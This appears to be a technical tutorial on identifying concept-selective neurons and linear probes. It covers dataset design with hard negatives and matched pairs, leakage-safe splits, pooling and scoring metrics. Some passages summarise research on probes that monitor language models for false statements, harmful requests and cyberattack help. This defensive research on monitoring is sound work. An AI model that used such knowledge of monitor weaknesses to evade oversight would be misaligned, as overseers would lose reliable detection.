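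Some evidence suggests that the extra work helps. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a text encoder to place equivalent answers close together and different answers far apart. The resulting uncertainty measure had a mean AUROC of 0.705 when the negatives were answers to other questions and 0.759 when they were different answers to the same question. The paper attributes the gap to topic, which is often enough to separate answers to different questions. However, this experiment trained a network, whereas a neuron search leaves the network unchanged and uses the negatives only to rank its existing neurons.

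It helps to report results on hard negatives separately. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) does this for ten concepts, reporting one score with all the negatives and another with only the hard ones. Each concept had 36 random negatives but only 2 to 8 hard ones, so a single unusual sentence could change the hard-negative score considerably. A few dozen hard negatives of each type would make that score steadier.

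Matched pairs keep everything the same except the concept. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), a study on decoding pictures from brain scans, changes one object, attribute or relation and keeps the rest of the scene the same, because the caption most similar to the correct one may not contradict anything in the picture.

Pairs also reduce noise. If a neuron's activations have the same spread in both groups and the two members of a pair have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty in the average difference between n positives and n negatives, in standard deviations, is

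√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If the examples are unrelated, ρ is 0 and this is the formula from the previous section. For example, 250 unrelated positives and negatives give an uncertainty of 0.09. If matching raises ρ to 0.8, the uncertainty falls to 0.04, which would otherwise take five times as many examples.

But pairs take a lot of work to make, and editing can leave traces. If software removes the pigment network from every negative photograph, a neuron may respond to the smooth patch left behind. The user can edit the positives too, for example by repainting some ordinary skin. Even perfect editing cannot separate properties that always change together. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained linear probes on contrasts between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that the probes also responded to other things that make a sentence more or less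 acceptable, such as plausibility. Grammaticality was still the stronger signal.

A good dataset usually needs all three kinds of negatives. Matched pairs and hard negatives test whether a neuron is specific to the concept, and random negatives test how it behaves on everything else.

### A two-by-two design for negated findings

"Negated finding" combines two properties, since the phrase must name a medical finding and also negate it. A two-by-two table gives the four possible combinations, with an invented example of each:

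| | Negated | Not negated |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical finding** | "No evidence of pneumonia" (positive) | "Evidence of pneumonia" |
| **Something else** | "The patient did not attend" | "The patient attended" |

Only the first cell contains positives. The other three contain negatives, but a random sample may include very few examples from some of them, which can hide a serious mistake.

Consider a neuron that fires on any negation, whether or not it concerns a medical finding. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the positives on which the neuron fires and the negatives on which it stays silent. The neuron fires on every positive. If 5% of the negatives contain negation, it stays silent on the other 95%, so its balanced accuracy is

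(1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975

If one third of the negatives contain negation, it becomes

(1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The neuron is the same in both cases. Switching to AUROC would not help, because it gives the same two numbers for a neuron that is either on or off.

A score of 0.83 still looks respectable, which is why it is better to score each type of negative separately. These are the balanced accuracies of three imaginary neurons:

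| The neuron fires on | Against affirmed findings | Against other negations | Against neither | Against an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any negation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Any medical finding | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Negated findings only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The equal mix shows that the first two neurons are flawed, but we need the separate scores to distinguish them and see what each one responds to as if it were the concept.

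Real neurons aren't usually just on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation goes up by 1 for negation and by 1 for a medical finding. It reaches 2 for negated findings, 1 for affirmed findings and other negations, and 0 for everything else. A threshold of 1.5 gives it a perfect score in every column, although it only adds up two ingredients. The user can check for this by comparing the effect of negation on findings with its effect on other things:

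(negated findings − affirmed findings) − (other negations − neither)

where each term is the neuron's average activation for that cell. The adding neuron gets (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. A neuron that outputs 1 for negated findings and 0 for everything else gets 1.

The difference matters for sentences like "No change in the pneumonia," which contains a negation and a finding but doesn't rule the finding out. The adding neuron would respond to it as strongly as to a real negated finding. The dataset should therefore have a fifth group for such sentences, including "cannot exclude pneumonia." It also needs positives without the word "no," such as "afebrile."

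The same approach works for images. A pigment network is both pigmented and arranged in a grid, so its negatives should include both evenly brown lesions without lines and pale skin crossed by a mesh of hairs.

### Expert units and the effect of harder negatives

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, an early study of language models, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) show what can happen when the negatives get harder. They searched for "expert units", single units that could recognise a concept. They studied ten models of that period, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and examined 414,720 attention and MLP units in the largest GPT-2 they tested.

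Their concepts were meanings of English words, such as "chair" in the sense of a professorship. They built two kinds of dataset:

- For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positives contained a word with a particular meaning and the negatives did not contain the word at all.
- For 297 "homograph" concepts, the positives were of the same kind, but the negatives contained the same word with a different meaning.

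Each dataset had 100 to 1,000 sentences on each side. Suau and colleagues recorded a unit's highest activation in each sentence and scored the unit by average precision, which is 1 when every positive ranks above every negative. In one model, the best unit scored above 0.90 for almost all the sense concepts, while scores for the homograph concepts varied widely. In the large GPT-2, some words had scores in both groups:

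| Meaning in the positive sentences | Meaning in the homograph negatives | Best unit, word absent from negatives | Best unit, same word in negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension: a temporary stop | A mixture with floating particles | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Chair: a professorship | A seat | 0.996 | 0.801 |
| Market: the customers for a product | The world of buying and selling | 0.996 | 0.524 |

The drop for "market" suggests that its best unit in the easier test was responding mainly to the word. The score for "inspiration" fell further, from 1.000 to 0.409. But the result for "suspension" shows that a single unit can sometimes separate two meanings of a word almost perfectly, at least when the meanings are very different.

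Labeling errors may have contributed to the lower scores. Suau and colleagues describe their sentence labels as weak and sometimes inconsistent. If a sentence is labeled with the wrong meaning, a unit that detects the word will still score well in the sense test, because the word is there either way, but the error lowers scores in the homograph test. Average precision also depends on the proportion of positive examples, which varied between datasets.

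Suau and colleagues then forced some of the top units to stay active while GPT-2 wrote. In one example, they gave it the opening of their own abstract and forced the 50 best units for "football," or 0.012% of the total. The model continued with a passage about coaches, passing and shooting. For "bird," forcing 40 units produced a story with no birds in it, 60 produced one about an invasion of house sparrows, and 200 made the model keep repeating the word "bird." Forcing the units for "lead" as an advantage in a race produced text that mentioned a podium, while forcing those for the metal produced text that mentioned zinc and copper. These results are evidence that the units can influence the topic and, for "lead," which meaning of the word the text reflects. But they are selected examples rather than a count over many texts, and forcing a unit to stay active doesn't show what it does in normal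 use.

They also ranked the units and reported the best one's score using the same sentences, and they describe no held-out sentences for checking it. This can inflate the score through luck. If 414,720 independent units produced pure noise on 100 positives and 100 negatives, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.69. Luck alone could not produce scores of 0.99, but it could raise the middling ones.

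### Pairs that differ only in the deciding words

More recently, Wu and Wei (2026) built matched pairs on a very large scale in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They wanted to predict how well probes that monitor language models would work. They first looked at existing safety datasets and found that the labels could often be predicted from the wording alone. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and short phrases in a text but not how the whole text fits together, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 public datasets where they could score it.

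Six new datasets each contain more than a million examples, arranged in pairs that are identical except for the words that decide the label. The simplest dataset labels statements as true or false. One pair consists of the statements that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) and that he served in the United States Marine Corps (false). The false answer is always the true answer for somebody else, so a probe can't identify false statements by their implausible answers. In another dataset, each pair shows the same conversation with two different policy rules, only one of which the conversation breaks, so a probe can't succeed by recognising harmful conversations.

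Pairs of harmful and harmless requests were harder to control. An AI model, Claude, wrote both versions and tried to keep as many words the same as possible, but half the pairs still differed by seven words or more. Certain words also kept appearing on one side. To correct this, Wu and Wei kept a running count and told Claude to use those words on the other side in later pairs. In one resulting pair, both requests mention a debt that a worker can "never" pay off. The harmful one asks how to hold her to it, and the harmless one asks how to help her out of it. When the writing was finished, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of 522,671 pairs in total.

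Even the simpler true-or-false pairs still contained some clues to which statement was true. Wu and Wei removed facts in which the subject and the answer shared a word, but similar spelling could still help. Someone who knows nothing about Genichi Kawakami would still guess that his given name is Gen'ichi rather than Angelo. A classifier that saw only one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

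With these datasets, Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC and found that it followed a fairly simple formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the size of the model in billions of parameters, D is the number of labelled examples, and A, α and B are constants fitted to the data. E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model. The rest of the formula describes how the error falls from 0.5, the error rate of guessing, towards E(N) as D grows. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowered the minimum error by about 14%. Halving the gap between 0.5 and the minimum error took 8,200 examples on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 240 on the largest,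 which has 72 billion. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

These results qualify the earlier finding that a few hundred examples are often enough for a linear probe. With just 32 examples, one type of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 7 of the 14 public datasets, but was close to chance on the matched true and false statements. Matching probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, since a model can't recognise a false statement about a person it has no information about.

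Someone building a probe for negated findings could adapt the same method. With the pair "no evidence of pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia," a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "no." A better pair would be "effusion, but no pneumonia" and "pneumonia, but no effusion" (an effusion is a build-up of fluid). Both contain the same words, but "pneumonia" is negated in only one of them. The labels have to apply to the word "pneumonia" rather than to the sentence, because both sentences contain a negated finding. Running a bag-of-words classifier on the finished dataset is a quick way to check how well the vocabulary alone still predicts the labels.

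### Discovery, tuning and confirmation sets

Once the examples are ready, the user divides them into three sets:

- The discovery set is for ranking the neurons.
- The tuning set is for choosing between options, such as which layer to read, how to combine activations from several tokens and where to put the threshold.
- The confirmation set is for testing the chosen neurons once, after all the other decisions.

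A 60/20/20 split is a reasonable start, but the confirmation set has to be big enough to give a useful estimate. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true value could easily be 0.85 or 0.95. Every important type of negative should appear in all three sets, or the user can't confirm that a neuron handles it.

The division shouldn't be random at the level of single examples, because some examples are nearly copies of each other. Doctors paste text from one note into the next, and clinics photograph the same mole at every visit. As an illustration, suppose each patient has four notes and the user assigns every note at random, with a 60% chance of the discovery set. For any note in the confirmation set, the chance that at least one of the patient's other three notes is in the discovery set is

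1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

The user puts all of a patient's examples in the same set. Otherwise, the confirmation set would mostly test the neuron on patients it was chosen to fit.

Like all the data from one patient, both members of a matched pair must stay in the same set, as must all the crops of one photograph and all the sentences generated from one template. If groups overlap, the user has to merge them. For example, if a doctor has copied a paragraph from one patient's note into another's, both patients belong in the same set.

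The right grouping also depends on what the user wants to claim. Dividing by patient tests whether a neuron works for new patients at the same hospital. A claim about other hospitals requires holding out at least one entire hospital for confirmation, and a claim about different writing styles requires holding out some authors. Wu and Wei divided their true and false statements by type of fact, so the types in the test set never appeared in training. For the harmful requests, they only kept each pair in the same split, which is a less demanding test.

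Performance can fall sharply when the test contains a new kind of example. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. The earlier scores came from generated text, and with real conversations they fell to 0.87 for high-stakes situations and 0.59 for instruction following. Similarly, if a user has only tested "no X" phrases, the neuron may not recognise "X ruled out."

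Grouping also affects how much evidence the examples provide. If each group has m examples and r is the correlation between examples in the same group, n examples are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. As an illustration, 200 sentences from 10 patients, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 42. Ten more patients would usually help more than another 200 sentences from the same ten.

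### How leakage shows up

Leakage occurs when the other two sets contain information about the confirmation examples and that information influences the user's choices. The simplest check is to split the data twice, once at random and once by group, and repeat the whole search each time. If the confirmation AUROC is 0.96 with the random split and 0.78 with the grouped one, the first score probably depended on near-copies of the confirmation examples in the other sets. The grouped test may also be harder for legitimate reasons, such as a new hospital's abbreviations, but 0.78 is still the better estimate of how well the neuron will work at such a hospital.

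Another check is to search for near-copies directly. In clinical notes, this works better after replacing names, dates and measurements with placeholders, since these may be the only differences between two notes. Checkervarty searched all the generated training sets for exact and near copies of the test conversations and found none. Wu and Wei looked for training requests that also appeared among their held-out requests and removed one pair. They also rejected a public dataset built from a single template because they measured 53.6% leakage between its training and test sets.

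A nearest-neighbor classifier can reveal the same problem. It gives each confirmation example the label of the most similar discovery example. If it does nearly as well as the probe, either the confirmation set is too similar to the discovery set, or the concept is so easy that it can be identified from wording alone.

Splitting matched pairs between the discovery and confirmation sets can have the opposite effect and lower the score. If "no evidence of pneumonia" is in the discovery set and "evidence of pneumonia" is in the confirmation set, the most similar discovery example has the wrong label. The copying classifier will then score below 0.5, and so may a linear probe that has memorised its training sentences. A score well below chance is a reason to check whether any pairs have been split.

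A single neuron can't memorise sentences in this way, because the search doesn't change its weights. But the search can still pick a neuron that responds to one patient's unusual history or one doctor's favourite phrase, and a near-copy of that text in the confirmation set will make the choice look correct.

Some drop in score between discovery and confirmation is normal even without leakage, because the top score among several hundred thousand neurons is usually partly due to chance. If the drop is large, the user may want to add new negatives and search again. The old confirmation set will then have influenced the search, so it can be added to the discovery or tuning data, but the new result needs a confirmation set from patients who aren't in any of the earlier sets.

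## Recording activations and scoring single neurons

The user runs the discovery set through the network and records the activations. Each neuron produces one activation per token or image position, so the user reduces these to a single number per example, then compares the numbers for the positive and negative examples.

### Where to record

In an MLP block, the user can record a neuron's value before or after the function σ. The value after σ is usually the better choice because the rest of the network receives it. For example, a neuron's value before σ might be −0.1 for every positive example and −4 for every negative one, which separates the groups perfectly. But if σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron outputs zero for both groups and passes on no information about the concept. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of image networks, recorded activations after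 σ. Suau and colleagues used the outputs of the linear layers, which come before σ.

In many current language models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity σ. This product can fall far below zero when a concept is present, so the user should look at the neurons with the lowest scores as well as those with the highest.

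It is hard to know in advance which layer to read. In the large GPT-2 model, Suau and colleagues counted a concept as found in a layer if at least one unit there detected it with an average precision of 0.95 or more. They found about 3.5 times as many concepts in the MLP layers that expand the activation vector as in the layers that feed the attention block, and over ten times as many as in the MLP layers that shrink the vector back to its original size. Part of this difference may arise because an expanding layer has four times as many units as a shrinking one.

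Results also varied with depth. Early layers had the most units that detected words absent from the negatives, but the first few blocks had hardly any that distinguished two meanings of the same word. A negated finding also depends on context, so searching only the first layers for one would probably fail. In image networks, *Network Dissection* found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and more objects and parts in the fifth. Recording every layer is the safest option, although it also adds candidates, so more will score high by chance.

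### From many activations to one

Researchers call this reduction pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several methods for linear probes, and they work in the same way for a single neuron with activations a₁ to a_T on a text of T tokens:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Last token | a_T |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + a_T) / T |
| Maximum | The highest of a₁ to a_T |
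| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any w tokens in a row |

Suau and colleagues took the maximum so that sentences of different lengths would be comparable. But a longer sentence gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value. Suppose a neuron's activations are pure noise, drawn independently from the same distribution for every token. If the positives have 20 tokens and the negatives have 10, the highest of the 30 values in any pair is equally likely to be at any token. The positive sentence therefore wins with probability

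20 / (20 + 10) ≈ 0.67

This gives the neuron an AUROC of 0.67, although it has nothing to do with the concept. Even "no evidence of pneumonia" is longer than "evidence of pneumonia", and if each word is one token, a neuron that produces only noise would have an AUROC of 4/7, or 0.57. The effect is usually smaller in real sentences because their activations aren't independent, but it applies to thousands of neurons at once. The user can check for it by computing the AUROC of sentence length alone, and can reduce it by matching the lengths of positive and negative examples.

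The mean has the opposite weakness. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on "pneumonia" and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.1 in one of 50. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, because averaging diluted a harmful passage that took up only a small part of the text. Probes that used a maximum did better. One of their designs combined the two methods by taking a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and then the maximum of those averages.

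The last token avoids both problems because every text has exactly one. In most language models, its activations can also reflect all the tokens before it. However, the last token is often a full stop, and a neuron that responds at "pneumonia" may be inactive by then.

None of these methods is consistently best in comparisons. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained linear probes on four language models to recognise sentences about environmental, social and governance issues in company reports and news. The last token worked best for environmental sentences and the maximum for the other two topics. They also built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. The mean correlated best with that number, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93.

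In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum over tokens was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the study fitted its directions at the last token, so the result mainly shows that directions fitted there don't transfer well to other tokens.

These results are all for probes, and single neurons may behave differently. For negated findings, a good solution is to read the neuron at the last token of the finding. This keeps the token count at one, but it works only when the negation comes before the finding.

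For images, the main ways to record a channel's activations are the average over all positions, the maximum, and the full map. Suppose a channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If a pigment network produces an activation of 5 at 20 positions and the rest are 0, the average is 0.51 and the maximum is 5. If a single hair produces an activation of 5 at one position and the rest are 0, the average is 0.03 and the maximum is again 5. The maximum therefore can't distinguish the hair from the network, while the average can be low for a small network even where its activation is strong. Keeping the full map avoids this choice but requires outlines of the concept in the images.

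### The formulas

Each example now has one number per neuron. In the formulas below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the neuron's averages on the positives and negatives, p is the share of positive examples, and s is the neuron's standard deviation over all examples.

| Score | Formula | Value for a useless neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₊ − μ₋ | 0 |
| Normalized neuron selectivity | (μ₊ − μ₋) / (μ₊ + μ₋) | 0 |
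| AUROC | (pairs in which the positive is higher + half the ties) / all positive-negative pairs | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ | p |
| Correlation | (μ₊ − μ₋) √(p(1 − p)) / s | 0 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | (active and positive) / (active or positive) | Depends on how common each is |

To compute average precision, the user sorts the examples from highest to lowest activation. Pₖ is the share of the top k that are positive, and Rₖ is the share of all positives that are in the top k. If three examples come out in the order positive, negative, positive, the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. The AUROC is only 0.5, because the negative ranks above one positive and below the other. An average precision means little without p, the share of all examples that are positive, which is 0.67 here.

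IoU works on binary values, so the user has to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. The other scores use the activations directly.

The difference of means depends on the neuron's scale. A difference of 2 is large for a neuron whose activations usually stay between 0 and 1, but small for one whose activations range up to 100. Normalized neuron selectivity is one attempt to correct for this. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted it from neuroscience to compare the class of images that activates a neuron most with all other classes. The score ranges from 0, for a neuron with the same average activation for every class, to 1, for a neuron that is active for only one class.

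Unfortunately, this score can be very high for neurons that hardly respond to anything. Averages of 0.02 and 0.002 give

(0.02 − 0.002) / (0.02 + 0.002) ≈ 0.82

while averages of 5 and 3 give

(5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25

Suppose the neuron with the tiny averages has an activation of 1 on 2% of positives and 0.2% of negatives, and 0 on everything else. Its AUROC is 0.51, so it is almost useless. If the other neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, its AUROC is about 0.998, yet normalized selectivity ranks it below the first neuron. Normalized selectivity also breaks down when averages can be negative. For example, averages of 1 and −0.9 give a score of 19.

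Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found many misleading scores of this kind in AlexNet. Of the 2,239 neurons they examined in one layer, 1,487 had a normalized selectivity above 0.9. One of these scored 0.9 for Monarch butterflies, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly pictures did, and every other neuron they found did worse on this measure.

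### Network Dissection and overlap

*Network Dissection* used pixel maps to label channels in the image networks of 2017. It worked as follows:

1. It recorded a channel's activations at every position in every image and set a threshold that only 0.5% of them exceeded.
2. It enlarged each activation map to the size of the labelled image, estimating the values between positions.
3. It marked every pixel where the enlarged map reached the threshold.
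4. It compared the marked pixels with those that people had labelled as the concept, and computed the IoU from the totals for the whole dataset.

A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, the one with the highest IoU became the channel's label. This standard is lenient, because an 8% overlap is enough when the marked area and the concept's area are the same size.

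The standard can also be impossible to meet. Suppose pigment networks cover 20% of the pixels in a custom dataset. A channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels, all of them on pigment networks, has an IoU of 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 and doesn't qualify. A user with outlined photographs should therefore use the tuning set to choose a threshold that marks an area closer to the concept's real size.

Raters checked the study's labels for the channels in AlexNet that they could interpret. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. To test whether individual channels were special, the researchers mixed the fifth layer's 256 channels by a random rotation, which keeps all the information but changes what each coordinate measures. The number of different concepts with a detector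 fell by 80%. This supports searching single channels, at least in that network.

Gale and colleagues later looked at three channels with the highest overlap scores for "bus" in two newer networks. Pictures of buses activated these channels more than other pictures did on average, but the two sets of activations overlapped a great deal. None of the three channels met an older standard for object detectors, which requires at least 75% of the 60 most activating pictures to show the same thing.

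### Testing the scores themselves

If scores disagree about the same neuron, the user needs a reason to prefer one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures for judging whether a description fits a neuron. It begins with an imaginary "pets" neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat.

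| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The activating pictures all fit both "pet" and "animal," so looking only at them can't show which description is right. Looking only at pictures that fit a description can't separate "dog," "cat" and "pet," because the neuron activates on all of those pictures. IoU falls when activating pictures don't fit the description and when fitting pictures don't activate the neuron, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

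Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on these mistakes. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. Either change should lower the score of a neuron that matched the original labels. A measure passed if the score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

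The tests covered simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly, as well as real neurons and linear probes from older image models and two versions of GPT-2. Some measures appear twice, once for predicting the label from the activation, as a concept probe normally does, and once for predicting from the label whether the neuron is active.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation; cosine similarity; F1; IoU; average precision (label predicts neuron) |
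| Failed with missing labels | Difference of means; AUROC (neuron predicts label); balanced accuracy (neuron predicts label); share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron |
| Failed with extra labels | AUROC (label predicts neuron); balanced accuracy (label predicts neuron); share of activating inputs that fit; correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs |
| Failed with both | Accuracy; rank correlation, on all inputs or on the same mixture |
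| Unclear | Average precision (neuron predicts label); WPMI, a measure based on mutual information |

The failures happened mainly because the concepts were rare. The table below shows how far a perfect simulated neuron's score fell when half the positive labels were missing. The columns give the share of inputs that contained the concept, and scores range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | About 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
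|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (neuron predicts label) | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Difference of means | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Correlation | 0.211 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If 1% of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, a perfect neuron is active on those 100 inputs. If 50 of the positive labels are removed, the neuron is still active on all 50 remaining positives, but its activations on the other 50 now count as false alarms. These are only 0.5% of the 9,950 negatives, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9975 and accuracy from 100% to 99.5%. The average activation on negatives rises by just 0.005, so the difference of means hardly changes either. IoU falls to 50 / 100 = 0.5 because it excludes the thousands of inputs where the neuron is inactive and the label is negative.

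Correlation passes because of the factor √(p(1 − p)) in its formula. When p is small, halving it divides the correlation by about √2, so it drops from 1 to 0.71 even though the difference of means stays almost the same. (The drop in the table is half as large because Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled correlations, which normally run from −1 to 1.)

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories instead of random changes to labels, and most of the results were similar. They also scored neurons whose purpose they already knew, such as the output neuron for a particular class, against both right and wrong descriptions. Correlation was best at ranking right descriptions above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but did far worse in one experiment when they added 1 to every activation, a change that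 makes no real difference to a network. AUROC with the neuron as predictor reached 0.76 and the difference of means 0.70. Most of the neurons they scored were output neurons, so the ranking may not hold for neurons deeper inside a model. Passing the two tests is also only a minimum requirement.

### What this means for a balanced dataset

Most custom concept datasets have about as many positives as negatives. On such balanced sets, AUROC and the difference of means fall considerably when labels are wrong, as the 50% column shows, so both are reasonable ways to rank neurons on a balanced discovery set.

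Ordinary average precision, which uses the neuron to predict the label, needs more care. It passed the experiments on real neurons, but in the extra-labels test its score hardly changed when half the simulated inputs were already positive. Doubling the positives in that case makes nearly every input positive, so any ranking has almost perfect precision.

A balanced dataset can still leave out the inputs that would expose a bad description. If we remove the cat from the six pictures, "dog" gets a perfect score on every measure in the pets table.

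For this reason, the user should also score the chosen neurons on a large random sample of ordinary inputs. Finding rare positives in such a sample takes a lot of labelling, but the user can reduce it by labelling only some of the inputs that don't activate the neuron. For example, if a neuron is above its threshold in 200 of 100,000 sentences, the user can label all 200 and a random 500 of the rest, then count each of those 500 as about 200 sentences when computing the score. Without this weighting, sentences that activate the neuron would be heavily overrepresented, which is the same flaw that made correlation fail on the mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

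Generated examples can cause a related error. If the positives come from a generator and the negatives are unchecked ordinary sentences, some of the negatives will contain the concept but lack the label for it.

### How rarity changes precision

Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of sentences with the concept (hits) and 5% of those without it (false alarms). If π is the base rate, the share of active cases that really contain the concept is

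precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

On balanced data, π is 0.5 and the precision is 0.45 / 0.475, or 95%. Now suppose only 1% of sentences in ordinary use contain the concept. Among 10,000 sentences, the neuron is active on 90 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives. The precision is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The neuron is exactly the same, with the same AUROC, but about six out of seven activations are now false alarms.

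For example, only 1,241 of the 721,536 pictures that Gale and colleagues used showed Monarch butterflies. For one neuron, they chose the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The gap was high, at 0.82, but more than 99% of the pictures above that threshold did not show Monarchs. At a much higher threshold, 59 of the top 60 pictures showed Monarchs, but about 95% of all the Monarch pictures fell below it.

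To reach 95% precision at a base rate of 1%, the neuron in the illustration would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 negative sentences. A small dataset can't show that the rate is this low. If a neuron has no false alarms on 250 negatives, its true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At a 90% hit rate, its precision would then be only 43%.

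The right base rate depends on where the result will be applied. In Lucieri and colleagues' collection, 67% of the images show a pigment network. At that rate, a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give a precision of 97%. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compared concepts with different base rates using a normalized average precision, which calculates precision as if every concept were equally common.

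### Which scores to report together

Since each score can hide a different weakness, a useful report on a neuron would include:

- the layer, whether the activations come from before or after σ, and the pooling method
- the averages and standard deviations for positives and negatives, so that a tiny response can't pass for a strong one
- the AUROC against each type of negative separately
- the correlation and average precision on a random sample of ordinary inputs, together with the share of positives in that sample
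- the hit and false-alarm rates at a threshold chosen on the tuning set, and the precision they imply at the expected base rate
- for outlined images, the IoU and the share of pixels that the threshold marks.

Normalized neuron selectivity can supplement these scores if the activations are never negative, but it isn't enough on its own for choosing neurons. AUROC is a sensible default for the first ranking on a balanced dataset, because it doesn't depend on a neuron's scale or require a threshold. The other scores can then show which of the top-ranked neurons respond too weakly, or to too many other things, to be useful.

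## Finding concepts spread over several neurons

Sometimes no single neuron separates the examples well, but the layer as a whole contains enough information to identify the concept. The next step is to combine the neurons into one score, z · v + b, where v gives each neuron a weight and defines a direction in activation space. The weights usually come from subtracting averages or training a linear probe.

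### Two ways to find a direction

The first method requires no training. It sets v = μ₊ − μ₋, so each neuron's weight is its own difference of means, regardless of the other neurons' activations.

A logistic-regression probe chooses all the weights together. It converts the score into a probability that the concept is present,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z · v + b)))

and training looks for the v and b that minimize

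average of −log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖v‖²

The term ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ determines how much it counts. This penalty is called regularization. A layer often has more neurons than the dataset has examples, so some set of weights will usually separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are arbitrary. Without the penalty, training could keep enlarging those weights forever.

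The user rescales each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the discovery set, then trains probes with about ten values of λ and keeps the probe with the best AUROC on the tuning set. Finally, the user divides each weight in v by its neuron's original standard deviation to get the CAV, a direction for the raw activations.

The two methods disagree when neurons are correlated. To see why, suppose the activations in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, with different averages but the same covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an example is positive are

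z · C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) + constant

because the squared terms are the same for both groups and cancel. With plenty of data and a small λ, logistic regression approaches these weights. If the neurons are uncorrelated, C⁻¹ only divides each difference by that neuron's variance. If they are correlated, each weight also depends on the other neurons.

A large λ weakens this correction. As the weights shrink towards zero, they approach

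v ≈ p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) / 2λ

where p is the share of positive examples. This has the same direction as the difference of means, so λ moves the probe along a scale between the two methods.

### Why a large weight can mislead

Suppose a pigment network raises neuron 1 by 1 and bright light raises it by 2, while neuron 2 responds only to bright light. These are illustrative activations for four photographs:

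| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, dim light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network, bright light | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No network, dim light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No network, bright light | 2 | 2 | 0 |

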